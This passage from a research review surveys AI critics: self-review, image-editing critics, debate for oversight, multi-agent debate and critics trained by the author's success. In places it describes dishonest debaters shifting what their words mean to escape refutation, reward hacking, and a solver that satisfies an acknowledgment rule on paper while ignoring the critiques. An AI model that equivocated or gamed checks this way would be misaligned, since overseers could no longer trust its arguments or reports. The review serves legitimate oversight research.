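**Self-review: 0.52 + 0.48 × (41/48) × (9/41) − 0.52 × (18/52) × (3/18) = 0.52 + 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.58**

**OpenAI's model: 0.52 + 0.48 × (27/48) × (12/27) − 0.52 × (1/52) × (0/1) = 0.52 + 0.12 − 0 = 0.64**

Half of the six-point difference comes from repairs and half from damage. Self-review had higher recall, 0.85 against 0.56, but catching 14 more errors did not lead to more repairs.

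| After the critic rejected a wrong answer, the author... | Self-review | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the wrong answer | 9 | 3 |
| Changed it to another wrong answer | 23 | 12 |
| Changed it to the right answer | 9 | 12 |
| **Total** | **41** | **27** |

When the author changed a wrong answer, it found the right one 28 percent of the time after self-review and 50 percent of the time after review by OpenAI's model. This difference could be due to chance. If it is real, OpenAI's model may have written more useful critiques, or it may have caught errors that were easier to fix. Comparing only the wrong answers that both critics rejected would help separate these explanations.

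The difference in false rejections is much clearer. Self-review rejected 17 right answers that OpenAI's model accepted, and the reverse never happened.

The weakest critic didn't change any answers. It rejected only two solutions, both wrong, and the author kept its answer each time. It also praised the reasoning behind one answer of 6 when the right answer was 133. Its reviews still doubled the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) used per problem. With the two stronger critics, each extra right answer took roughly 24,000 to 26,000 tokens.

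### How the author hid a bad critic

Self-review did little damage because the author ignored 15 of its 18 false rejections. The author changed its answer after the other three, and each change made a right answer wrong because each problem has only one right number. In one case, the author changed its answer from 17, which was right, to 7 after the critic wrongly argued that some of the circles the author had counted must coincide.

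If the author had accepted all 18 false rejections, it would have scored only 43. With OpenAI's model as the critic, it would have lost one correct answer by doing the same, and scored 63. Its actual scores with the two critics were six points apart, but they would have been 20 points apart if it had accepted every false rejection.

The figure of 43 is slightly too low. A fully obedient author would also have changed the nine wrong answers that the actual author kept. At the actual author's usual success rate, two or three of those changes would have been correct, giving a score of about 45 or 46, still well below the starting score of 52.

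The author showed what Tanveer calls "revision inertia", but it did so selectively. It kept 83 percent of the right answers that self-review rejected and only 22 percent of the wrong ones. It may have checked the critiques, or it may have been more confident in its right answers. Either way, its freedom to reject critiques saved up to 15 answers, which supports the critique-only design when the critic raises many false alarms. However, the author can also reject good critiques, as in the team with a lone reviewer that Yang and colleagues studied.

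Other authors may be worse at telling good criticism from bad. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers told a chemistry model that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. Depending on its stage of training, the model abandoned 22 to 32 percent of its right answers and corrected only about 6 percent of its wrong ones. However, it received no critique to evaluate, so it had less information than Tanveer's author.

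The false-rejection rate shows the problem with self-review before an author acts on any critique. A developer who counted only damaged answers would see three and might conclude that self-review was safe. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests AI reviewers of hardware designs, recommends measuring the false-rejection rate explicitly. The reviewers it tested rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs.

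### How far Tanveer's result generalizes

The experiment used one author, one round of revision and 100 problems of similar difficulty. Tanveer also showed every critic only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, because a limit on how much text OpenAI's model could process per minute had left 29 percent of its reviews empty in an early run. A critic might reject a sound solution if the steps that justify it were cut. This could have contributed to the false rejections from self-review, although the other critics saw the same shortened text.

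Even after this change, the limit cut off 16 percent of the reviews by OpenAI's model, and Tanveer counted those as acceptances. The model's true recall may therefore be higher than 0.56, as the paper notes, and its true false-rejection rate may also be higher than 1 in 52.

The paper's title attributes the differences to the critics' capability. But each critic came from a different family of models, and three critics are too few to separate the two effects. The harshness of self-review may not be typical. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Like Tanveer, they found that checking by a model from another family generally helped more than self-checking. However, the models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers.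 The advantage of using a different model may therefore hold more widely than the reason for it in Tanveer's experiment.

### One image editor, better instructions

The image experiment in *LEDGE* (Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026) includes a critic that makes no mistakes by the standard of GenEval, a test in which software checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old image generator, to make four images for each of 553 GenEval prompts. Of the 2,212 images, 888 passed and 1,324 failed.

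The critic was Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that can read images as well as text. It could keep each image, write an instruction for editing it, or set it aside for review. A separate model, VAREdit, carried out the instructions. The edited image counted as final without anyone approving it.

The researchers wrote a program that produces perfect edit instructions from GenEval's reasons for failing an image. For example, if a prompt asks for four handbags and the software detects two, the program writes an instruction to add two more, for a total of exactly four. No real critic could work this way, because the program uses the test's result. The researchers also ran the program on images made from other prompts and used the output to train Qwen3-VL-8B to diagnose faults.

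| Source of the instructions | GenEval score | Failed images repaired, of 1,324 | Correct images broken, of 888 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 42.2 | – | – |
| One general instruction for every image | 49.9 | 246 | 63 |
| Ordinary critic | 50.9 | 226 | 23 |
| Trained critic | 59.4 | 420 | 18 |
| Perfect instructions | 64.3 | 512 | 0 |

GenEval's score is an average across six kinds of task, so it differs slightly from the share of images that pass. The formula gives that share, which for the trained critic is (888 + 420 − 18) / 2,212, or 58.3 percent.

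The perfect instructions broke nothing because the program never issued any for a correct image. The ordinary critic issued instructions to change 65 correct images, and the editor broke 23 of them, or 35 percent. Overall damage was small because the critic issued no instructions for most correct images. Unlike Tanveer's author, the editor could not refuse a bad instruction.

The general instruction quoted the prompt and said to leave the image unchanged if it was already correct. With this instruction, the editor repaired more images than with the ordinary critic but broke nearly three times as many. Still, the editor received every correct image and broke only 7 percent of them. A specific but mistaken instruction may therefore be more likely to break a correct image than a vague one, although the 65 images the critic misjudged may also have been unusual.

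The ordinary critic's main weakness was failing to act. It sent only 53 percent of the failed images for editing and set aside another 35 percent for a human reviewer. The experiment had no such reviewer, though one might have rescued some of these images. Some of the critic's instructions were also badly wrong. For images with too few objects, it gave 84 instructions to remove objects and only 33 to add them, though the software may have miscounted the objects in some of these cases.

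Training raised the share of failed images that the critic sent for editing to 89 percent and lowered the share of correct images it sent from 7.3 to 6.5 percent. About a third of the edits to failed images succeeded with either critic, so the trained critic's advantage came largely from sending more failed images for editing, including some harder ones that the ordinary critic had not sent.

As training went on, the critic's diagnoses kept improving, but it also began to edit more images that were already correct. The researchers had decided in advance to choose the version of the critic with the best diagnoses among those that edited at most 10 percent of correct images in a separate set.

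### Faults that survive perfect instructions

Even with perfect instructions, 812 of the 1,324 failed images, or 61 percent, failed again after editing. In more than half of these, an object the editor was supposed to add was still missing. In others, the editor used the wrong colour or put an object in the wrong place. About 10 percent had a new fault in something that had been right before.

A second editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, left almost the same share unrepaired. On images from a stronger generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 68 percent of failures remained unrepaired even with perfect instructions. Fewer of these images needed repair, and the trained critic raised the score only from 72.0 to 76.0, while perfect instructions raised it to 81.2.

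In a sample of 374 failed images, editing with perfect instructions fixed 37 percent, and generating a new image fixed 16 percent. But for the 58 images with the wrong number of objects, generating a new image worked about as well as editing, fixing 15 compared with 13. A better critic would do little to help this editor fix those images.

Text models also struggle to use good feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten chances to correct their wrong answers. Another model, with access to the right answer, explained what had gone wrong without revealing that answer. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 percent below the accuracy they could have reached by using all the feedback. An AI classifier, which agreed with human annotators 96 percent of the time, classified most of the remaining errors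 as failures to use clear and accurate feedback.

The explanations helped Llama 4 Maverick reach 73.3 percent on AIME, 26.7 points more than when the feedback only marked its answers as wrong. Tao and colleagues gave their models only that simpler feedback, so their results probably understate what a good critique can do.

### How reliable are the image scores?

GenEval's software supplied the labels that trained the critic and also scored the results, so the critic could have learned to pass the software's checks without following the prompt. To test this, one annotator checked 40 repairs from each source without knowing the source. The annotator confirmed 80 percent of the ordinary critic's repairs, 60 percent of the trained critic's and 70 percent of those made with perfect instructions. After adjusting for these rates and subtracting broken images, Agarwal and colleagues estimated 158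 net corrections for the ordinary critic, 234 for the trained critic and 358 for perfect instructions. The order stays the same, but the trained critic's lead over the ordinary one shrinks from 9.0 to 3.4 percentage points. These estimates are rough because each sample had only 40 images.

The researchers also scored the images with software from another benchmark. The trained critic still did much better than the ordinary one (an average of 61.2 against 53.9) and nearly matched the "perfect" instructions (61.5). Some of the "perfect" instructions' advantage may therefore be specific to GenEval.

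Automatic scoring could also make the editor look worse than it is. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) cites a comparison in which people judged 96.7 percent of a newer model's images correct, while GenEval passed only 82.1 percent. Some of the images that GenEval still failed after the editor received perfect instructions may have been acceptable to a person. But the annotator also rejected many repairs that GenEval had passed, so the 61 percent could be too high or too low. Both editors are also modest models by current standards, and a stronger one might leave far fewer faults.

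### When a critic needs to be precise

A critic can do harm even if its reports lead to as many repairs as a better critic's. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had two small language models revise their answers to instructions that included requirements a program can check, such as length or format. They varied what they told the models before the revision.

| Feedback before one revision | Requirements met afterwards (%) |
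|---|---|
| *Before revision* | *84* |
| Critic that could not see the instruction | 70 |
| No critique, just a request to revise | 87 |
| Critic that could see the instruction | 88 |
| Perfect list of unmet requirements | 90 |

The critic that could not see the instruction led to 90 repairs, almost as many as the 98 from a bare request to revise. But the models broke 331 requirements after its reports and only 56 after the bare request. The critic had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331. It had not mentioned the other 146, which the models broke while changing something else, and the formula leaves out this kind of damage.

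Hiding the whole instruction from the critic is an extreme test. When Kumar and colleagues hid only the detailed requirements, as if they were in a system prompt that the critic could not read, the share of requirements met still fell by 8 points.

Asking a critic for explanations and fixes may also make it reject more correct work. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six AI reviewers rejected 10.6 percent of correct programs when they gave only a verdict. The rate rose to 14.0 percent when they also had to explain the verdict, and to 16.0 percent when they had to add a fix as well. The share of faulty programs they accepted stayed at about 1 percent. If a critic's complaints lead straight to edits, the extra rejections could result in damage to working code.

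Narrowing a critic's job can prevent damage, but it can also reduce the number of repairs. *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (2026) compared a general review with one limited to arithmetic on 200 problems, 124 of which were solved correctly before review. The general review repaired five answers and damaged three, while the limited one repaired one and damaged none. The final scores were almost the same, at 126 and 125.

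How much precision matters depends on the reviser. Tanveer's counts can show this if we keep the critics' decisions fixed and change only the author's response. The first row below gives the measured scores, and the other two are calculated.

| How the author responds | Right answers after self-review | Right answers after review by OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| As in the experiment | 58 | 64 |
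| Makes the same repairs but obeys every false rejection | 43 | 63 |
| Repairs every error the critic flags and keeps every right answer | 93 | 79 |

Self-review becomes the better critic with an ideal reviser, because its high recall helps and its false alarms do no harm, but it is much worse with an obedient reviser. A critique-only design can therefore tolerate an imprecise critic if the author can tell good objections from bad ones. If the critic's changes take effect without a check, as in the image experiment, the critic must be precise and the reviser must be able to carry out the repair.

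Improving only the critic would soon stop helping Tanveer's author. If self-review had flagged all 48 wrong answers and no right ones, but the author still repaired only 9 in every 41, the final score would have been between 62 and 63. That is slightly lower than the score with OpenAI's model, even though that model missed 21 of the errors.

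## Debate: defending an answer or rewriting it

Researchers use "debate" for two methods that treat revision in opposite ways. In debate for oversight, two models defend opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Each debater criticizes the other's case but cannot rewrite it, and a debater that quietly rewrites its own case can escape refutation. In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually before a vote.

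### Two sides and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the first method for training models on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two models take turns making short statements about a question, up to a limit, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

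Debate is meant to let the judge decide without following the whole argument. Suppose one debater presents the result of a long calculation and the other believes it is wrong. The second debater can say which half contains the mistake, then which quarter, and so on until they disagree about a single step that the judge can check.

Irving and colleagues made this precise with an analogy to complexity theory. A judge with limited computing time who looks at answers directly can settle questions in the class NP, where a proposed solution is quick to check. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

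### Holding a debater to its claims

Narrowing down a dispute works only if the claim under attack stays the same. In debates that OpenAI researchers staged between people in 2019, the claim often changed. One person argued honestly for the right answer to a tricky physics question, and another argued for a wrong one. Even motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably tell which answer was right. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, or changed what they meant by a word once someone challenged it.

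For example, a debater might claim that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7), by arguing that there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debater can defend the first count by listing 2, 3 and 5, or the second by listing 5 and 7, depending on which one the opponent attacks. Each count seems right by itself, but together they include 5 twice, and a judge who sees only the disputed count may not notice.

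Cross-examination is meant to stop this. The opponent can question a copy of the debater that has seen the debate only up to an earlier point, and show the judge its answer. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent will attack, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. Here the opponent would ask whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy answers no, the second part is false. If it answers yes, the opponent can attack the step that adds the two numbers. If different copies give different answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

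Cross-examination makes it harder to change a claim without saying so, but a debater can still openly concede a point. In theory, it also extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP. A dishonest debater can still present an argument so long or confusing that neither side can find the mistake, and an opponent who doesn't know where the mistake is won't know what to ask.

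### Does debate help the judge?

The results depend on what the debaters know that the judge does not. In experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, and debate helped. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that without this advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. These summaries come from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which also reports a new test without hidden texts.

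The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which argued about little-known scientific and technological developments. One defended a true statement and the other a false one, and each had three turns. The judges were people or less capable models, and they chose between the statements both before and after reading the debate. About half of the people began with a false belief about the general topic.

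| Judge | Right before the debate (%) | Right after the debate (%) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | Yes |

Another group of people judged by consultancy, questioning a single model that might be arguing for the wrong answer. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which is no real change. Earlier experiments also favoured debate over consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the human judges' errors in those consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

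The gain for people is less impressive than it looks. With two statements to choose from, guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so a group that starts at 41.3 percent would improve even if the debate left everyone guessing. The consultancy group started at about 50 percent and could not improve this way. The final 57.6 percent is also too low to rely on a single judge. In a larger pool of participants, judges who rated their confidence after the debate at 75 or more out of 100 did better, and were right 74 percent of the time.

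Carro and colleagues also told each debater to argue one consistent line. They feared that models trained to be truthful would otherwise exploit ambiguous wording and end up at the same position. Their results therefore apply to debaters told to defend a fixed claim.

Two other papers tested debate for its original purpose, providing training rewards. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weaker judge grades a stronger model's answer while seeing a critic's argument, and the paper compares this with consultancy and with seeing only the answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model writes a solution, another criticizes it, the first replies, and a judge decides. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning from an AI judge's feedback. In both set-ups, the critic argues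 about the solution but does not change it.

### When the judges revise too

Some judges in Carro's experiment discussed the case after the debate and could then change their answers. The discussion did not help the human judges, whose accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. Combining separate judgements by majority vote worked better. The majority was right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it.

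Discussion sometimes made AI judges less accurate. The researchers set up panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and gave some copies a true belief about the topic and others a false one. When the panel had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Without that requirement, accuracy barely changed, but judges in the minority switched sides about three times as often as judges in the majority. Minority judges who were right gave in more often (25.8 percent) than those who were wrong (17.7 percent). In panels made up of different models, minority judges who were wrong gave in more often, though this reversal was clear only with seven judges.

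### Agents that rewrite their own answers

In the version of multi-agent debate that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, each model, or agent, first answers the question alone. It then receives the other agents' answers and an instruction to revise its own, using them as advice. This can repeat for several rounds before a majority vote decides the final answer. Every agent acts as author, critic and reviser, and no separate judge compares an agent's old answer with its new one.

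In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked how much of the benefit of debate comes from the discussion and how much from voting on several answers. They ran five copies of a small model on seven tests, including arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, average (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9 | 72.4 |
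| Vote after two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |

Voting without discussion did best. For Qwen, however, the difference came from the arithmetic test, where the vote scored 99 percent without discussion and 76 percent after two rounds of it. On the other six tests, the two methods averaged 73.2 and 73.4 percent, respectively. For Llama, the immediate vote still led by about 2.5 points with arithmetic excluded. With three GPT-4 agents on four tests, the two methods scored nearly the same. Overall, discussion seems to have rarely improved on a vote and sometimes made the results worse.

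Choi and colleagues also found a reason why earlier papers had reported larger benefits from discussion. On grade-school mathematics problems, discussion scored 75.3 percent and voting 67.0 percent with an older method of extracting answers from the text. When the researchers told each agent to write its final answer in a fixed format, discussion scored 88.7 percent and voting 94.0 percent. The older method had missed many correct answers, and discussion seems to have made more of them readable.

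### Why discussion may change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model in which each agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls. An agent with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one gives the right answer 60 percent of the time. When it reads the group's answers, it adds a ball of the matching colour for each one.

Suppose that five such agents read all five answers, including their own. On average, three of the five are right. An agent then has 3 + 3 = 6 balls for the right answer out of 5 + 5 = 10, which is still 60 percent. In a lucky round all five answers are right and the belief rises to 80 percent. In an unlucky round only one is right and it falls to 40 percent. These changes cancel out on average. In general, if an agent has *S* balls, a share *p* of them for the right answer, and reads *n* answers:

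**Expected belief after a round = (pS + pn) / (S + n) = p**

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is one example, because it goes up and down but the expected profit is zero after any number of rounds.

In this model, discussion can make a vote slightly less accurate. If the five agents vote before they talk, the majority is right 68.3 percent of the time. After one round of discussion, each agent is still right 60 percent of the time, but the majority is right only 66.7 percent of the time. The agents have all read the same answers, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and voting works best when mistakes are independent.

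The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that each agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds for identical agents that all read one another, but may not hold for agents that see only some of the others. The second, which matters more for critics, is that agents only count answers, so a convincing refutation influences them no more than a wrong answer given without an argument. The theorem therefore describes what happens if criticism carries no information of its own, and experiments are needed to determine whether real criticism carries any.

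As a check, Choi and colleagues tracked the agents' average accuracy over five rounds and found it mostly flat. But their figures appear to start after the first exchange. A Qwen model working alone got 81 percent of the arithmetic questions right, while the five agents averaged 54 percent in round 1. On the logic test, accuracy fell from 49 percent in round 1 to 40 percent in round 5. Unreadable answers may explain some of this, but debate seems to have lowered accuracy rather than left it unchanged.

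Agents can talk each other out of right answers. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) tried to prevent this by promising agents a payoff for being correct. The promise did not significantly reduce how many right answers they abandoned, and in many cases they abandoned more.

Several later papers change the model to give right answers more weight. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents state how confident they are. If they tend to be more confident when they are right, the expected belief in the right answer rises with each round. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains agents so that their private critique of what they read tends to favor the truth, which has the same effect. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the martingale result alongside a rival theory, in which a single right answer in the group makes right answers more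 likely in the next round.

Another solution is to restrict revision. Choi and colleagues locked an agent's answer as soon as it was right, which raised Qwen's average after five rounds from about 71 to 83 percent. This requires an answer key, so it shows only how much could be gained by preventing agents from changing right answers to wrong ones. A practical version let agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. It scored 75 percent, better than unrestricted discussion but slightly below a vote without discussion.

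### A precise reviewer that the solver can ignore

In the martingale model, every agent is equally open to influence. Yang and colleagues measured how open a solver is to criticism, using the two mathematics teams described at the start of this report.

In the reviewer's team, a planner breaks down the problem before the solver starts. The reviewer's diagnosis goes in a separate advice field, which the solver can ignore. In the group, three peers can revise a shared answer. Each first states how confident it is and may suggest an answer, and this poll determines who speaks.

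Yang and colleagues define uptake as the share of useful critiques that are followed by a different candidate answer. A critique counts as useful if the answer it rejects is wrong. Changing one wrong answer to another therefore counts as uptake, so they measure repair separately.

| Measure (%) | Reviewer's team | Group of peers |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1 | 64.4 |
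| Wrong answers flagged | 75.4 | 87.2 |
| Useful critiques that changed the answer (uptake) | 33.6 | 93.5 |
| Useful critiques that led to the right answer | 5.1 | 28.6 |
| Right answers that survived a false alarm | 92.1 | 70.8 |
| Problems solved on the first submission | 72.8 | 78.6 |
| Problems solved within three submissions | 85.2 | 89.2 |

The scores in the last row overstate both teams' performance, because after a failed submission, an evaluator that knew the right answer reported the failure and gave a hint. Scores on the first submission are closer to ordinary use.

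The solver changed its answer less often than the group, but that explains only part of the difference in repairs. When it changed a wrong answer after a useful critique, it found the right one 15.1 percent of the time, compared with 30.6 percent for the group. If it had changed its answer as often as the group but still succeeded 15.1 percent of the time, about 14 percent of useful critiques would have led to repairs, closing less than half of the gap. Many of the replacement answers were wrong, as in the experiments on self-correction.

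The freedom to ignore advice also protected correct answers. The paper's rates imply that the reviewer's team repaired about 270 answers after warnings and damaged about 70, while the group repaired about 1,490 and damaged about 840. The group's net gain was about three times as large, but it damaged about 12 times as many answers.

### Where the group's lead came from

These counts cover only changes that followed a warning. Yang and colleagues also compared the first and last candidates within each attempt, whatever caused the change. By this measure, review raised accuracy by 5.8 points in the reviewer's team and 6.7 in the group. That 0.9-point difference is much smaller than the group's 5.8-point lead on first submissions. The gains include later attempts, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that the group often had a better answer before anyone reviewed it. Three models considered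 each problem, and Choi and colleagues showed that having several answers to choose from can help even without discussion.

One of the paper's examples fits this explanation. The group began with a slightly wrong set of numbers, a peer proposed a correction, and all three eventually accepted it. But that peer had already given the same answer in the opening poll, so the correction replaced one member's answer with another's.

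The example from the reviewer's team is also less clear than it appears. The problem asked for the largest starting value that keeps a certain sequence from growing without limit. The solver answered 1. The reviewer correctly objected that slightly larger values also work and proposed √(1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹), but the team still submitted 1 and failed. The paper presents this as a good correction that the team ignored, but the reviewer's number was also wrong. The right answer is 1 + 2⁻²⁰²⁰, which is very slightly larger. If the solver had adopted the reviewer's number, uptake would have gone up but the answer would still have been wrong.

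### Making the solver listen

Yang and colleagues tried three changes to the reviewer's team. The first required the solver to begin by acknowledging the reviewer's points. The second placed the critique in the solver's working text, next to the current answer. The third allowed more rounds of review before each submission.

| Version | Uptake (%) | Solved on first submission (%) | Solved within three (%) | Tokens per problem |
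|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with retries, no reviewer | – | 57.4 | 78.8 | 48,000 |
| Reviewer's team | 33.6 | 72.8 | 85.2 | 400,000 |
| With forced acknowledgment | 20.0 | 71.0 | 82.5 | 402,000 |
| With advice in the working text | 24.7 | 74.5 | 86.3 | 422,000 |
| With more rounds of review | – | 74.8 | 86.3 | 557,000 |
| Group of peers | 93.5 | 78.6 | 89.2 | 616,000 |

(One of the paper's graphs gives uptake as 17.5 percent with forced acknowledgment and 22.7 percent with advice in the working text.)

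Requiring the solver to acknowledge critiques backfired, because it could satisfy the instruction by writing the required sentence and then repeating its old answer. A developer who checked only whether the solver had responded to each critique would have seen perfect compliance.

Putting the advice in the working text led to higher uptake and more solved problems than forced acknowledgment, while using about 5 percent more tokens. The team with this change also solved slightly more problems than the original team, but its uptake was lower, so higher uptake cannot directly explain that improvement. Yang and colleagues suggest that the change helped earlier in the process, so that fewer of the easier problems reached the stage where they measured uptake.

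More rounds of review brought a similar improvement but took more computation. They also raised the share of false alarms that damaged a right answer from 8 to 18 percent.

None of these versions allowed the reviewer to change the answer directly. The group's members could, but the group also differed in approval and shared information, and it used about 50 percent more tokens, which could also have raised its score.

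The ranking also depends on the model. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on 835 problems with Gemma 3 27B, a weaker model from Google, the solver acted on 9.2 percent of useful critiques, while the group acted on 74.2 percent. Yet the reviewer's team solved more problems, 65.6 percent compared with the group's 58.7 percent. On first submissions, the group scored 38.3 percent, below the 42.6 percent that a single Gemma model scored by answering once without review.

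## Training a critic by whether its advice works

In the debate experiments, a solver ignored most of the useful criticism it received. Developers can try to prevent this by having the author revise its work after reading the critique, and training the critic with a reward if the new version is right. The critic still only comments, but the training favours comments the author can use.

The method also saves labour. OpenAI needed contractors to rank critiques when it trained CriticGPT. If the work is a program with tests or a problem with a known answer, a computer can check the revision, so nobody has to grade the critique.

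### Rewarding the critic for the author's success

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to programming problems with a method called CTRL. The author and the critic started as the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder, and only the critic changed during training. Each critique contained an analysis, suggestions and a verdict on whether the program was correct.

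The critic first learned to imitate critiques that a model had written after seeing each program's test results. It then wrote several critiques of the same program without seeing any test results, and the author revised the program using each one. Reinforcement learning made the critic more likely to write critiques like those whose revisions passed every test.

The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems. All figures are percentages of all the problems.

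| Critic | Repaired | Damaged | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *No review* | – | – | 7.88 |
| Untrained | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| After imitation | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
| After reinforcement learning | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |

Most of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from preventing damage. When the critic was trained by imitation alone, its advice led the author to break 38 percent of the correct programs. Reinforcement learning cut this to 11 percent. With five rounds of review, the author solved 16.24 percent of the problems, about twice its original rate.

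The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger author. GPT-4o's score on the same problems rose from 20.61 to 25.45 percent in five rounds. On another set of problems, LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did slightly better with the untrained critic than with the trained one.

The critic's verdicts improved much less during reinforcement learning. Its average F1 score for recognizing right and wrong programs rose from 61.2 to 68.6 during imitation, when it learned from real test results, and then only to 69.1. Reinforcement learning raised its score for one of the two kinds of program and lowered it for the other.

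### Three rewards and two bad habits

A useful critic needs two skills. Discriminability is its accuracy in telling sound work from faulty work, and helpfulness is how much its critiques improve the revised work. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tested whether rewards based on the author's answers teach both. They used small models with 3 billion parameters and grade-school mathematics problems, and tried three rewards:

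| First answer → revised answer | Correctness of the revision | Change in correctness | Weighted towards corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

With either of the first two rewards, the critic became cautious. It encouraged the author to leave its answers alone, so the author changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but left many errors in place. With the third reward, the critic became aggressive. The author fixed more errors, but the critic's suggestions also made it more likely to change right answers to wrong ones. In all three cases, the critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind.

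Xi and colleagues suspect this happened because the rewards depend on the author's answers and never directly on the critic's verdict. The rewards in the table may also explain why the habits differed. For any given first answer, the first two rewards both give the critic one more point for a right revision than for a wrong one, so it is not surprising that they had the same effect. The third also gives a full point for fixing a wrong answer, but only 0.2 for preserving a right one.

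A short calculation shows how this affects a critic that is unsure. Let *q* be the probability that the answer is wrong, and let *p* and *d* be the chances of repair and damage after an objection, as in the formula at the start of this report. If the author never changes an answer the critic accepts, objecting earns more on average when:

**q·p > w·(1 − q)·d**

Here *w* is what the critic gains when a right answer survives. It is 1 under the first two rewards and 0.2 under the third. In the invented case from the start of this report, *p* is 0.4 and *d* is 0.5. Under the first two rewards, the critic should object only if the answer is more than 56 percent likely to be wrong. Under the third, it should object if that likelihood is above 20 percent.

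A critic with better judgement would score higher under all three rewards. But the rewards train its judgement only indirectly, because the result also depends on how well the author revises.

### Judgement first, advice second

Critique-RL's remedy is to train the two skills in order. In the first stage, the critic earns a judgement reward, *J*, which is 1 if its verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 if not. The second stage adds a revision reward, *R*, which is 1 if the revised answer is right. In each stage, training tries to maximize the average of one of these quantities:

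**Stage 1: J − β × KL(starting critic, current critic)**

**Stage 2: R + β₁ × J − β₂ × KL(stage 1 critic, current critic)**

KL divergence measures how much the probabilities a model gives to possible outputs differ from another model's. Subtracting it discourages changes that would erase what the critic has already learned. The β values set the weight of each term. The paper gives β₁ as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another, but reports that the choice makes little difference.

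The next table shows average results with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, as both author and critic. The gains are in percentage points over the author's accuracy without a critic.

| Training of the critic | Correct verdicts (%) | Gain on three familiar tests | Gain on two unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 71.9 | 1.76 | 1.90 |
| CTRL | 75.5 | 5.13 | 3.25 |
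| Critique-RL | 84.6 | 9.02 | 5.70 |

Critique-RL beat CTRL by about 4 points on the familiar tests and 2.5 on the unfamiliar ones. Xi and colleagues report the best result from each stage of training, so a developer may see smaller gains.

The order of training may matter less than having a separate reward for judgement. With the smaller 3-billion-parameter model, the full method scored 48.6 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems. Skipping the first stage lowered the score only to 47.6 percent, because the second stage still rewarded correct verdicts. Replacing the revision reward with either of the other two lowered it by less than a point.

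### Did the advice cause the improvement?

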